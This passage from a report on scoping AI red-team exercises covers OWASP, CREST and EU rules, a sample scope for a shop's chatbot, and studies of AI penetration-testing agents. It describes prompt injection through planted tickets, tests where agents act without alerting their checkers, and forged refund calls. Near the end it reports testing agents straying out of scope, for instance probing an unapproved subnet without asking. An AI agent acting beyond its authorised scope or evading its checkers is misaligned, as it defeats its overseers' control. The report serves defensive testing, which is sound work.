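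The parts on agents and retrieval fill this gap by telling testers to combine both kinds of test. An MCP server, for example, may be open to SQL injection like any other web service. A company whose chatbot neither retrieves documents nor uses tools has little reason to read those parts, though it still has servers and credentials to protect.

For full red team exercises against agents, the Exchange refers readers to the *Agentic AI Red Teaming Guide*, which it produced with the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), an industry association. The guide sorts its tests into twelve categories, which OWASP's January 2025 guide had already listed from a draft. Several categories cover controls that a traditional penetration tester might overlook. In "checker-out-of-the-loop" tests, testers try to make an agent act without alerting the person or program that is supposed to check it. Other tests follow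 the damage from one compromised agent to the systems it can reach, or check whether investigators could trace an agent's actions back to their cause. The Exchange suggests adding attacks on the human approver, such as sending so many requests that the person stops reading them. All of these tests start from the agent, so testing the servers and gateway still requires a separate plan.

### Which risks come first

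OWASP's best-known AI document, the Top 10 for LLM Applications, ranks risks but doesn't explain how to test for them. Only the first two entries kept their places in the new edition, which came out in early August 2026.

| 2026 rank | Risk | 2025 rank | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | 1 | Input that changes the model's behaviour in unintended ways |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | Private data in answers, logs, tool calls and other outputs |
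| 3 | Excessive agency | 6 | Tools with more functions, permissions or independence than they need |
| 4 | Supply chain | 3 | Compromised models, data or deployment platforms |
| 5 | Data and model poisoning | 4 | Tampering with training data or retrieved documents |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption | 10 | Requests that overload the system, run up costs or copy the model |
| 7 | Misinformation | 9 | Wrong output that a person or program relies on |
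| 8 | Hidden context exposure | 7 (as system prompt leakage) | Leaked system prompts, tool descriptions and internal rules |
| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 | Flaws in the similarity search behind retrieval |
| 10 | Improper output handling | 5 | Model output that other software uses without checking it |

Earlier editions relied entirely on a vote by practitioners. For 2026, the project also collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, and categorized the 6,639 that had enough detail, as Respan explains. The vote counted for three quarters of the final ranking and the incidents for one quarter.

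The two sources disagreed most about misinformation, which came near the bottom of the vote and near the top of the incident count. Prompt injection ranked first for the third year running despite relatively few recorded incidents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026). On incidents alone, it would have dropped out of the top ten. The project's leaders think companies work so hard to stop prompt injection that few successful attacks reach a public database. They may be right, but it's also possible that victims rarely notice or report these attacks, or that voters overestimated the risk.

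The evidence on excessive agency is stronger because the vote was consistent with the incidents. In an OWASP announcement (2026), Michael Bargury, whose company Zenity sponsors the project, concludes that businesses should "contain what a fooled agent can reach before it acts". Zenity has a commercial interest in agent security, but Bullwinkel and colleagues gave similar advice based on their work at Microsoft. Testers can check whether a company has followed this advice.

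OWASP's Top 10 for LLM applications is a poor basis for scoping a stack test. Missing login checks and SQL injection are covered by OWASP's older Top 10 for web applications, which ranks broken access control first. In December 2025, OWASP announced a third list for agents that use tools. The shop's assistant has a web interface, a model and a refund tool, so its owner would need all three lists. A contract should also state the edition, because LLM06 meant excessive agency in 2025 and now means unbounded consumption.

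### How to recognise a competent tester

CREST, an international nonprofit that accredits security firms, has written a standard for organisations that test AI-enabled systems. In CREST's announcement of 28 July 2026, Simpson (2026) describes the forthcoming Security Testing of AI standard as a set of "technology-agnostic requirements". The standard is separate from CREST's rules for testers who use AI in their own work.

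CREST opened accreditation under its AI testing standard on 25 August (Tarre, 2026, *CREST launches AI testing standard for cyber firms*). To accredit a firm, CREST assesses its expertise, methods, tools and quality controls, and the evidence it uses to support its conclusions. The standard covers the whole system, including prompts, retrieval, data sources, memory, tools, APIs and any other systems that act on the model's output.

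A firm must already hold CREST's penetration testing accreditation or apply for both together. This partly closes the gap in the AI Exchange's general section, since a firm that can test a model should also be able to test the database behind it. But the published lists of what the standard covers don't name inference servers or credentials, so a buyer should add them to the order.

Accreditation applies to the firm, which can still sell a narrow test if that is all the customer wants. Salivio (2026), in *Capture The Bug wins CREST AI security testing accolade*, points out that accrediting a provider doesn't make the systems it tests secure. Salivio named the first four accredited firms in November: Capture The Bug from New Zealand, Cyberis Reply and CyberLab from the UK, and Swarmnetics from Singapore. A company that insists on the accreditation therefore has few firms to choose from for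 now. More may follow, since Compare the Cloud's *Testing the testers* reports that non-members can apply too. Buyers can also use the vendor evaluation criteria from OWASP's *AI Red Teaming & Evaluation* project.

### What government bodies recommend

NIST treats red teaming as one part of managing the risks of AI. In July 2024, it published the final generative AI profile for its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*. The profile encourages planners to decide which stage of the system's life they are examining, where the risk comes from, and whether it lies in the model, the infrastructure or the wider ecosystem. OWASP's January 2025 guide names the profile, the framework and NIST's advice on secure software development for generative AI as the main references on scope.

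The framework clearly allows for tests of infrastructure but leaves the planner to work out what that includes. It is also voluntary. For a gateway or database, NIST's general catalogue of security controls is more concrete, and US federal agencies have to use it.

The *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety*, from Japan's AI Safety Institute, organises the work into steps. Testers start with individual prompts and go on to attack the entire LLM system. The guide gives roles to experts on the AI system and to the manager responsible for developing or providing it, and it covers red teaming both before and after release. An annex explains each process in practical terms, and a supplement gives examples of the documents a team should produce. A company running its first test may find the annex and supplement more helpful than another list of threats.

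The UK Government's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* lists the OWASP AI Exchange and the LLM Top 10 among its references. This gives OWASP's advice some official backing but doesn't make it mandatory, because the code is voluntary.

### Where the law requires testing

Two EU laws contain explicit testing duties, but neither would normally apply to a shop with a support assistant.

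Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to evaluate their models, including by "conducting and documenting adversarial testing", and to give the models and their physical infrastructure adequate protection against cyberattack. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, which only very large training runs exceed. The explicit testing duty concerns the model, and it doesn't apply to a business that simply rents the model. Article 15 requires high-risk systems, such as some used in hiring, to withstand attempts to exploit their vulnerabilities, but it doesn't prescribe a red team exercise.

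The European Commission published a code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Providers can sign it voluntarily and use it to show that they comply with the Act. Its safety and security chapter is meant for the same small group of providers as Article 55. Signatories commit to protecting their models against outside attackers and insiders, and the code lists red teaming as one way to check those protections. This is closer to an infrastructure test than what Article 55 requires, but the infrastructure is the model developer's.

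The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) applies to financial firms and doesn't single out AI. Under Article 26, regulators select firms based on their importance to the financial system and their technology risks. Those firms must carry out threat-led penetration testing, a red team exercise based on intelligence about real attackers. They run the test on live systems that support critical or important functions, and their defenders don't know about it in advance.

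Such a test would cover a bank's AI assistant if the assistant supported one of those functions. If the test includes an outside supplier, such as the company that hosts the model, the bank must make sure the supplier takes part. DORA therefore gives a selected bank a stronger basis than the shop has for asking to test another company's inference server. Most other financial firms don't have to run these exercises, but they must test the systems behind their critical functions at least once a year.

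The United States had a narrower requirement until January 2025, when President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order that required developers of the most powerful AI models to report their red team results to the government. Contracts can also require testing. OWASP's January 2025 guide cites Microsoft's Customer Copyright Commitment, under which Microsoft promises to defend customers against certain copyright claims and start-ups must carry out red teaming that includes security.

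### Coverage and timing compared

The table shows which parts of a deployment stack each document names. The entries for the manual are based on OWASP's summary and NeuralTrust's account of the draft, and those for the CSA guide are based on its twelve categories. The table omits NIST's and Japan's guides because they organise testing mainly by type of risk or by step.

| Document | Model and prompts | Retrieval | Tools and agents | Gateway and credentials | Inference server | Whom it binds |
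|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP guide, 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Nobody |
| OWASP manual, 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not named | Not named | Nobody |
| OWASP AI Exchange | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not named | Nobody |
| OWASP LLM Top 10, 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mainly tool permissions | Mainly overload and supply chain | Nobody |
| CSA agentic guide | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mainly agent permissions | Not named | Nobody |
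| CREST standard | Yes | Yes | Yes | APIs only | Not named | Firms that want the accreditation |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Yes | No | No | No explicit test | Protection required, no explicit test | Providers of models with systemic risk |
| DORA, Article 26 | If critical | If critical | If critical | If critical | If critical | Financial firms that regulators select |

OWASP's 2025 guide covers more than the other voluntary documents, although it lists techniques without full procedures. A company could reasonably take the scope of its test from that guide, the layers and reporting rule from the AI Exchange, and the order of work from the manual.

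None of these documents appears to specify how often to test, or how fast an attacker to assume, when exploits can be written in hours. The AI Exchange recommends testing regularly, and at least before deployment. The 2025 guide calls for periodic checks and a new test after each fix, and has an appendix on continuous monitoring and testing. The automated tests in the manual could run several times a day, but they repeat attacks the team already knows. They also start when the company changes its own software, whereas a newly disclosed flaw in a gateway can make a system vulnerable without any such change.

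DORA sets the clearest timetable. Selected firms must run a threat-led test at least every three years, though a regulator can ask for more or fewer tests, and the active phase must last at least twelve weeks. That length suits simulating a patient attacker who wants to stay hidden. Because the scenarios come from current threat intelligence, under the existing rules a bank could also simulate an attacker who moves in hours. *AI raises new questions about what penetration testing proves* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that 81% of firms providing threat-led tests use AI beyond experimentation, though with limited autonomy.

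The AI Exchange comes closest to defining an attacker's resources in its instructions for evasion tests, which look for inputs that make a model give wrong answers. Under these instructions, testers keep searching for as long as the likely attacker could and would. In one example, that attacker is an experienced machine learning expert with several days available. The principle would work well for software exploits too, but testers need to update the estimate of effort regularly, since a model may now do a few days of expert work in a few hours.

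Britain's NCSC urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments after two OpenAI models broke into the Zero Energy cyber range, according to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026). In March 2026, attackers reached Langflow 20 hours after its advisory was published. Under DORA's default timetable, a bank that finished a threat-led test that month might not have to run another until 2029.

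## Writing the scope and rules for one exercise

No published guide can list what a particular company's exercise should attack, so whoever orders the exercise has to write its scope and rules. The shop's support assistant is the example here, with some invented details.

The shop runs an open-weight model on its own inference server. An open-source gateway, which the shop also runs, sends most questions to that model. It sends difficult questions to an outside provider and switches to a second provider if the first is unavailable, so it holds keys to both. The document store takes in pages from the staff wiki and old customer tickets. The model has three tools, which let it look up an order, refund up to $50 on an order, and send email from the support address. All this runs on a cluster (a group of linked machines) that the shop rents from a cloud host and also uses for its website and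 sales reports.

### The harm and the attacker

In the Cloud Security Alliance's *Considerations When Including AI Implementations in Penetration Testing* (2024), the testing firm Schellman advises clients to ask what the worst outcome would be and to have the testers simulate it. For the shop, the worst outcomes are a thief reading other customers' records or collecting refunds on their orders. Each becomes a goal that testers can prove they reached, either by reading the record of an invented customer in the live database or by refunding an order that belongs to a second test account.

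Devansh's *AI pentest scoping playbook* recommends mapping every entry in OWASP's LLM Top 10 to test cases. This produces broader findings, but testers who work through the list entry by entry may never combine two small flaws into a theft. The shop uses its two goals to direct the exercise and sets minimum coverage so that testers don't spend all their time on one promising route.

The scope must also state the attacker's access, budget and time. The shop assumes a stranger who can open a customer account and use a model that has no safeguards and is roughly as capable as this year's best. The attacker has 72 hours, including nights, and $5,000 for model calls, enough to pay for two of the Windows exploits in the Anthropic study. The shop doesn't assume a richer attacker, such as an intelligence service, because thieves are more likely and a bigger budget would make the exercise longer and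 more expensive.

### Inventory, owners and trust boundaries

The inventory should include components that customers never see. Diagrams go out of date, so the shop also checks what is running on the cluster and which outside services bill it. Devansh provides dozens of questions for this step, such as where the company stores its keys and who controls what enters the document store.

| Component | What an attacker would want | Who runs it | Who must agree to a test |
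|---|---|---|---|
| Front end and API | Customers' accounts | Shop's web team | Shop |
| Gateway | Provider keys and conversations | Shop's platform team | Shop |
| Inference server | Conversations and processor time | Shop's platform team | Shop, within the host's rules |
| Document store | Personal details in tickets | Shop's support team | Shop |
| Tools | Credentials for orders, refunds and email | Shop's web team | Shop |
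| Logs | Passwords, and a chance to hide an attack | Shop's security team | Shop |
| Rest of the cluster | The website and sales data | Other teams at the shop | Those teams |
| Hardware under the cluster | Other companies' data | Cloud host | Host |
| Two outside models | Answers at the shop's expense | Model providers | Each provider |

The shop then marks the trust boundaries, the points where data or requests pass between parts that deserve different levels of trust. There is one at the front end, where customers' messages come in, and there are others between the model and its tools, between the assistant and the rest of the cluster, and between the gateway and the outside providers. The boundary around customer tickets is easy to miss because strangers write the tickets, but the document store keeps them next to the staff's wiki pages, where they look like the shop's own material. Each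 boundary should have at least one test that tries to cross it.

### Permission from other companies

The large cloud hosts let customers attack their own rented systems without asking first. Microsoft has not required approval for penetration tests on Azure, its cloud service, since June 2017. Google doesn't require notice either, according to its *Cloud Security FAQ*, but customers must follow its terms and make sure that tests affect only their own projects. An outside firm testing on Azure needs the customer's written authorisation, which Microsoft won't grant on the customer's behalf.

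AWS, Amazon's cloud business, lets customers run penetration tests on their own accounts without approval, but a red team exercise counts as a "simulated event", for which they must request permission and describe the plan and its risks. AWS's *Vulnerability Reporting* also limits tests without approval to listed services. Connect Customer, a managed customer-support service, isn't on the list, and AWS doesn't allow customers to run penetration tests on it. A shop that bought such a service instead of building its own assistant would have to rely on the host's tests.

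Cloud companies that specialise in AI processors can be stricter. CoreWeave requires customers to request permission for intrusive or disruptive tests at least 14 days ahead. NVIDIA allows limited tests of its cloud, with prior written approval and in coordination with its security team. Nebius lets customers scan the software they store on its platform but holds them liable for what their contractors do. Fluidstack's *Acceptable Use* policy bans any security testing of its services or infrastructure, including port scans, which check which network services a machine offers. On a strict reading, the shop couldn't even scan its own inference server there. These terms are worth checking before choosing a host.

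Permission to test a rented system doesn't extend to the host's own systems or its other customers. Microsoft encourages testers to try to break out of its shared containers, the isolated environments where customers' programs run. As soon as they succeed, they must stop and report it rather than explore Microsoft's network, collect secrets or run more code. If the shop used Azure, its testers could move from the gateway to the sales reports, since the shop owns both, but not into the hardware underneath.

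Model providers' rules are harder to apply, because a single hostile prompt can test both the shop's application and the provider's safeguards. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* allows security testing of systems the customer owns, but a separate clause forbids bypassing the guardrails in Anthropic's products without prior authorisation, for example by prompt injection. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit "unsolicited safety testing" and "circumventing our safeguards", but its *Safety best practices* encourage developers to red-team their own applications, including with prompt injection. OpenAI probably means that customers may attack their own product but not the model's safeguards. The policy doesn't state this, so the shop should ask OpenAI for a written answer.

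A mistake in the scope or rules could take the assistant offline for real customers. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* page lists prompt injection as a sign of misuse and says repeated violations may lead to restrictions on the user's Google account. OpenRouter's *Red Teaming* policy requires prior approval for adversarial tests on its hosted gateway to many companies' models. Approval generally takes five business days, and testers who don't get it risk account bans.

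Until both of its providers agree, the shop sets the gateway to send the testers' conversations only to the self-hosted model. The testers can still attack the gateway and look for its keys, but their report must list the outside models as untested.

The testers may also need permission to use their own tools. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* relaxes some safeguards for approved security teams. Anthropic aims to review applications for its Red Team Access tier within two weeks but is currently taking longer. An outside firm must apply in its own name and get separate approval for client work. OpenAI's similar tier, Daybreak Red, is for internal use only, so a firm should ask whether it may use it for a client's test. Because there are several such reviews to wait for, the shop should send its requests at least a month before the exercise.

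### Where the testers start and who knows

Production, the live system that customers use, has the real permissions, data and alarms, but a mistake there can harm customers. Testers can break things safely on a replica, but the results may not hold for the live system. The OWASP AI Exchange recommends testing with the same model versions, prompts, tools, permissions and configuration as in production. The shop chooses production for most of the exercise because it wants to know whether its staff would notice an attack. It builds a replica for tests that could delete data or affect customers. A ticket with hidden instructions could appear in a real customer's conversation, so testers may plant one in production only if the instructions are harmless and concern a test order.

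Testers can start with full knowledge of the system or with none. Starting with none shows how much a stranger could find out, but the shop would pay for days of exploration. It is also less realistic than it used to be, since the gateway's source code is public and an attacker can use a model to study it quickly. The shop gives the testers its diagrams, code and settings, but no passwords except those for their test accounts. They must record which steps depended on inside information, because a real attacker might have taken longer to find those steps or missed them.

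An outside attack tests whether someone without access can get in. If the attack fails at the front end, testers learn little about the systems behind it. An assumed breach gives testers access that an attacker might gain through a new flaw, such as the ability to run code on the gateway. It can't show how likely such a flaw is, but testers don't have to wait for one to appear. The shop uses both and allows 72 hours for each.

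Defenders who know about the exercise can work alongside the testers and fix flaws the same day. They will also watch more closely than usual, so the shop won't learn whether they would have noticed a real attack. The shop therefore tells only a control group, made up of the head of security, the head of the platform team and a company lawyer.

Correspondence with the cloud host could reveal to the defenders that the attack is an exercise. Azure's automatic abuse detection sometimes flags legitimate tests, and Microsoft advises customers to reply with their authorisation and a description of the test. Someone in the control group should send that reply, so that the defenders don't see it.

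### Minimum coverage for each layer

The testers must work through the whole list of minimum coverage even if they reach both goals on the first morning. Each entry should be specific enough that someone can later check whether the testers did it. For example, "search the document store as two different customers and check whether either can see the other's tickets" is better than "test the document store."

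The AI Exchange advises testers to confirm that each control works in normal use before they attack it. Otherwise they can't tell whether the attack defeated the control or the control never worked. They should also send forged tool calls to the access checks without going through the model. If the $50 refund limit exists only in the system prompt, nothing will enforce it once an attacker has taken over the model. The Exchange also recommends testing single messages and long conversations separately, because an attack that fails in one message may succeed after ten.

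### Limits and the power to stop

Since one goal is to reach customer records, testers could easily see real ones, so the shop plants fake records for them to find. If they still come across a real record, they must stop, tell the control group and delete any copy, much as Microsoft requires when testers accidentally reach data on its systems. They may continue only when the control group agrees.

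The testers may spend up to $5,000 on their own models, which matches the attacker's assumed budget. Their messages can also make the assistant call outside models at the shop's expense, so the shop sets a separate limit of $1,000 for those calls. It enforces this limit in the providers' account settings where possible, because a faulty script could run up a large bill before anybody noticed. Testers who find a provider key may make one small request to prove that it works. The shop then revokes the key and replaces it.

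Hosts restrict tests that try to overload a system. Microsoft bans customers from running denial-of-service tests on Azure and refers them to approved simulation companies. AWS's *DDoS Simulation Testing Policy* allows simulated floods of traffic only if a company in its partner network runs them. These rules also apply to a replica on the same host. The shop instead runs a smaller test, in which one account sends slightly more requests than the gateway should accept.

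The head of security can stop the exercise at any hour without consulting anyone, and the head of the platform team is the deputy. A phone call may be too slow when AI agents are carrying out the attack, so both have a switch that disables the testers' accounts and blocks their network addresses. They should use it if customers lose service, spending reaches a limit or a real intruder appears. The testers log the time and source address of every attack to help the control group recognise a real intruder.

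### The finished scope

Devansh recommends a scope document of 10 to 20 pages. The addresses, contacts and inventory take up that space, but the people who approve the exercise can use a one-page version.

| Item | What the shop has decided |
|---|---|
| Goals | Read an invented customer's record; refund another test account's order |
| Attacker | A stranger with a customer account, a strong model without safeguards and $5,000 |
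| In scope | Front end, gateway, inference server, document store, tools, logs and the shop's other systems on the cluster |
| Out of scope | The host's own systems, other companies' data, and the outside models until their providers agree |
| Environment | Production, with a replica for tests that could delete data or affect customers |
| Starting access | 72 hours from a customer account, then 72 hours from code running on the gateway |
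| Knowledge | Diagrams, code and settings |
| Defenders | Not told; a control group of three knows |
| Minimum for the front end | Call every API endpoint without a login and as the wrong customer |
| Minimum for the gateway | Try every administrative function; search files, settings and logs for keys |
| Minimum for the inference server | Check for known flaws; try to reach it from every other application on the cluster |
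| Minimum for the document store | Add text through a ticket and a wiki page; search as two customers |
| Minimum for the model | Try prompt injection through chat, tickets and the wiki, with repeated attempts |
| Minimum for the tools | Send each tool forged requests, including a refund above $50 |
| Minimum for the cluster and logs | Try to reach the website and sales data from the gateway; try to alter the logs |
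| Customer data | Stop at the first real record, report it and delete any copy |
| Money | $5,000 for the testers' models and $1,000 for the assistant's calls to outside models |
| Disruption | No denial-of-service tests |
| Who can stop it | Head of security; deputy, head of the platform team |
| Urgent findings | To the control group within an hour |
| Permissions | Written agreement from the shop, the host where its rules require it, and each model provider |

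### Three scoping mistakes

If testers attack only the chat window, their report will consist mainly of prompts and success rates. It may look reassuring if the assistant resisted, say, 488 of 500 attempts. But it won't contain server addresses, software versions or credentials, and it may not explain what an attacker could have done with the 12 prompts that worked. Such a test would have missed the open endpoints at McKinsey. Devansh warns against the opposite mistake of testing the web application and ignoring the model. A buyer can detect either mistake by comparing the report with the inventory.

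Another mistake is to exclude the gateway as "third party" because outsiders wrote its code and it sends requests to outside companies. Devansh's template sensibly excludes online services that the client doesn't control, but the shop does control its gateway. If the gateway is excluded, the report will probably mention this in a sentence near the beginning and show the untested gateway in its diagrams, but readers won't learn whether the provider keys are safe. The shop should decide what is in scope by who runs each component and whose credentials it holds. If the shop used a hosted gateway such as OpenRouter, its testers couldn't attack the service without permission, but they could still check how the shop stores its own keys and how quickly it can revoke them.

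The third mistake is to use a replica whose permissions differ from those in production. Suppose the replica's refund credential works only for the testers' own orders. The testers trick the model into trying to refund someone else's order, the payment system rejects the refund, and the testers report that the permissions stopped the attack. If the production credential can refund any order, the same attack would succeed in production. A replica with broader permissions than production leads to serious findings that engineers can't reproduce on the live system. Before the exercise, the shop should compare the two sets of permissions and correct or list every difference. The testers should also record whether each finding came from production or the replica.

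## Choosing between human testers and AI agents

The shop has decided what testers may attack and must now decide how much of the work to give to AI. In a human-led test, people choose and carry out the attacks, though AI may draft the report. In a human-guided test, a person sets the direction while an AI agent runs most of the commands. An autonomous agent receives a goal and a scope, then works alone until it finishes or runs out of time.

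Commercial testing is still mostly human-led. *How AI is Changing Penetration Testing* (Jones, 2026) reports a CREST survey of 62 security providers, 69% of which used AI in penetration tests, mainly to draft reports, summarise and analyse data.

### How a testing agent works

A testing agent combines a language model with a program, often called a harness or scaffold, that runs the commands the model writes. Suppose an agent starts with code running on the shop's gateway and has to find the provider keys. The model lists possible tasks and picks one, such as searching the gateway's settings. It writes a command, the harness runs it, and the model reads the output. If the command failed, the model corrects it or moves to another task. If the output contains something that looks like a key, the agent tries to confirm that it is one. The loop repeats until the agent reaches its goal or uses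 up its budget.

Developers often split these jobs among several components. An experimental agent from the security firm NCC Group has separate components that write commands, check them, summarise their output and decide strategy. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) describes ARTEMIS, an agent developed at Stanford University. Its supervisor assigns tasks to sub-agents, and a triage module tries to reproduce each finding before submitting it. ARTEMIS summarises its progress from time to time so that it can clear the model's working memory and continue for hours.

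A finding is easiest to check when the target's response clearly shows whether a flaw exists. *Demystifying AI Exploits*, a Mandiant guide (Czarniak, 2026), explains that agents do well with memory flaws because a crash proves the flaw exists, as it did in Anthropic's N-day study. They do worse with flaws in permissions and business rules. For example, if an agent opens an order, the server's reply doesn't show whether the agent should have been allowed to open it.

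Testers can get round this by planting a secret on the target, one of several checks listed in *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives* (Dolan-Gavitt, 2025). For example, the shop could put a random code in its invented customer's record. An agent that reports the code has almost certainly read the record, and a simple program can check that the code matches.

### Comparisons with professional testers

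Lin and colleagues compared ten professional testers with ARTEMIS and several other AI agents on a university's live computer science network, which had about 8,000 machines. Each professional received $2,000 for up to ten hours of active work. The researchers scored each flaw by severity and technical difficulty, and counted only the first ten hours of ARTEMIS's runs.

One version of ARTEMIS, which combined models from several companies, came second overall, and nine of its 11 reports were valid. Another version, which used only OpenAI's GPT-5, beat five of the ten professionals, but only six of its 11 reports were valid. The professionals submitted 71 reports in total, and only two were invalid.

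ARTEMIS could work on up to eight targets at once, while one professional noted a vulnerable server and never went back to it. Both versions of ARTEMIS also broke into an old server that the professionals gave up on because its web page would not load in their browsers. But eight of the ten professionals found a way to control a Windows machine through a graphical web page that ARTEMIS had trouble using. ARTEMIS also mistook some failed logins for successful ones.

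The paper's abstract compares a cost of $18 an hour for ARTEMIS with $60 for a professional, but the $18 is for the GPT-5 version. The version that came second cost $59 an hour, almost as much as a professional. Neither ARTEMIS figure includes the wages of the researcher who watched the agent throughout. However, these are 2025 models, and newer ones are much more capable.

The newest controlled comparison, *Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), also covers people working with an agent. The researchers matched 40 testers in pairs, mainly by experience, and randomly chose one member of each pair to use the coding agent Claude Code, running on a Chinese model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Each tester had eight hours to attack an identical network with a public zone and several internal ones. The researchers also ran the agent once on its own.

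| Result | 20 testers without AI | 20 testers with AI | Agent alone, one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed findings | 5.6 on average | 15.3 on average | 22 |
| Score, weighted by severity | 26.75 on average | 65.95 on average | 76 |
| Findings on the internal network | 3 testers | 13 testers | None |
| Actions outside the permitted scope | 8, by 2 testers | 505, by 15 testers | 73 |

Working alone, the agent produced more findings than the average tester in either group, but it never got past the public zone because it kept working on one application. One tester saw the agent stall on the same application and told it to try another, which led into the internal network. A test can therefore produce many findings without getting past the first layer.

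AI assistance also made the testers' attacks more alike. Of the 13 who got inside with AI, 12 entered through the same application. Two testers without AI got in through the network's gateway, which none of the assisted testers managed to do. The group without AI also found 11 high- or critical-severity flaws that the other group missed, and one of its members had the highest individual score in the study.

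Reviewers had much more to check when testers used AI. They examined 411 reported findings from the assisted group and rejected about a quarter. They examined 139 from the other group and rejected about a fifth. Some of the rejected findings were repeats of a real flaw rather than false alarms. The rejection rates were fairly close, but reviewers had to reject about four times as many findings from the assisted group. The model cost about 5% of what each tester was paid.

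One run with an inexpensive model is weak evidence that agents can't get deep into a network alone, and GPT-6.2 Astra solved AISI's Zero Energy range without human guidance. The evidence that assistance helps human testers is stronger, since the assisted tester found more than the unassisted one in 18 of the 20 pairs.

OWASP's *LLM Exploit Generation Guide 2.0* (2026) compared human-guided and autonomous attacks on live targets. It concluded that both approaches reduced the expertise an attacker needs, but neither eliminated the need for it. The project's first study, OWASP's *LLM Exploit Generation v1.0* (2025), used a deliberately vulnerable practice website, and the locally run DeepSeek models failed even the preliminary tasks. Open-weight models have improved a lot since then.

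### Why agents fail

*Watching Agents Work*, Koyalwar's audit for the security company ProjectDiscovery, shows how much AI agents have improved. The audit, presented in August 2026, tested Anthropic models up to Opus 4.8 and four open-weight models on 54 practice websites, without source code or hints. Between them, the open-weight models solved 52 of the 54, and the Anthropic models solved 48. Kimi K3 alone solved 45, for a total of $24.09.

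Koyalwar then read the logs of all 54 failures. In 46, the agent attacked the right flaw but couldn't finish the exploit. It failed to find the flaw in only one. One agent worked out the whole attack correctly but formatted one character wrongly. Another found the right server name in a settings file, then sent 24 requests in a row to the wrong server. An experienced person watching either run could probably have corrected the mistake in a minute.

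Lin and colleagues came to nearly the opposite conclusion. When they gave ARTEMIS hints about four flaws it had missed, it found each of them at least once, which suggests that it had trouble spotting flaws, not exploiting them. The size of the search probably explains most of the disagreement. Koyalwar's agents each faced a single website built around a flaw, while ARTEMIS had to choose among thousands of machines.

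Wiz Research and Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges* supports this explanation because it varied the size of the search. The researchers built ten websites with flaws modelled on real ones and tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on them. When pointed at one website at a time, the agents solved nine of the ten challenges for less than $10 per success. When told to search the whole domain that hosted the websites, they solved fewer challenges, and each success cost 2 to 2.5 times as much. In these broader searches, the agents jumped from site to site and rarely followed up a promising lead.

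In three of the nine solved challenges, the agents succeeded in only 30% to 60% of runs. At a 30% success rate, five independent runs have an 83% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.7⁵). Repeating a failed test costs only about $2, but each repeat gives defenders another chance to notice.

Wiz Research and Irregular also describe a real investigation into how an intruder got in. An agent made about 500 tool calls in an hour and found nothing, while a person found an exposed management page with a default password in about five minutes. The comparison is unfair to the agent because the researchers had given it three web directories from an earlier search as a starting point, and the person watched it fail before running a much larger search. Still, the agent never looked beyond those three directories.

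These results suggest that the shop would do better giving an agent one component and a clear goal instead of the whole cluster. People can choose the component, recognise dead ends and fix nearly finished exploits.

### What a noisy attack shows about defenders

OWASP's new guide reports that autonomous agents were often noisy and repetitive, while human-guided attacks could be quieter. Noise here means activity that defenders could notice, such as failed logins, rapid scans and unusual commands.

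Attackers' agents are noisy too. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, studied intrusions that used ARTEX, the framework that Politico linked to the attack on the European Commission. OffSeq's summary of that work, *ARTEX and AI-Powered Red Teaming Tools* (2026), describes heavy traffic, quick tests of stolen credentials and repeated self-correction. Huntress, another security company, counted more than 270 commands in one hour of ARTEX-assisted activity (*ARTEX Intrusions*).

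The noise makes these attacks detectable, but many still succeed. *Agentic Attacks in the Wild* (McCarthy and Ramati, 2026) describes ways to detect them and reports "explosive growth" in successful attacks over three weeks in November.

Suppose the shop's staff notice an autonomous agent after it has run 300 commands on the gateway in an hour. This shows that the alarm for unusual volume works and that somebody responds to it. The staff might still miss a person who uses one stolen credential to read a few records an hour during the working day, because that might never set off the alarm. If they miss the agent, the result is more informative, because they would probably miss the quieter attack too.

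The exercise therefore needs both a quiet attack and a noisy one. The quiet one should come first, because the noisy agent would set the defenders searching for an intruder. Testers should also avoid relying on one well-known tool, because defenders may recognise its traces without being able to detect the same behaviour from another tool.

An AI deployment also gives intruders an unusual place to hide. *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* (Cruz, Bareil and colleagues, 2026) describes Unit 42's investigation of an attacker who used AI agents to break into a company's network within hours. The Unit 42 team warns that attackers can run such agents on the victim's own AI services, which hides the agents' traffic among ordinary requests and leaves the victim with the bill. At the shop, all such requests would pass through the gateway. The testers could send some of their agent's requests to the self-hosted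 model and see whether anyone notices that they don't come from customers.

### Keeping a testing agent inside its permission

The experiment by Yu and colleagues suggests that one person isn't enough to keep an AI agent within its limits, though a participant at a CREST roundtable, quoted by Jones, said, "The AI guard rail is me." All the assisted testers told the agent what it was allowed to attack, yet 15 of the 20 runs went outside those limits. Four runs accounted for 87% of the 505 forbidden actions, but going outside the limits was still far more common with AI than without it.

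Some agents went out of scope. One found an additional subnet (a section of the network) and began testing it without asking. In another run, the agent listed attacking a forbidden network as one of several options, and the tester selected it. The agent treated that choice as permission, even though it had recognised that the network wasn't in the original scope. ARTEMIS never left its scope on the university network, but a researcher and an IT staff member were watching for that.

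Yu and colleagues recommend enforcing the scope outside the model. The shop could send all the agent's traffic through a proxy, a server that forwards requests only to approved addresses. The agent can't change the proxy's rules, so they apply even if the model no longer has them in memory. An address list isn't enough for the refund tool because requests for test orders and real orders go to the same address. The proxy must also read each refund request and block those for orders that aren't on the testers' list.

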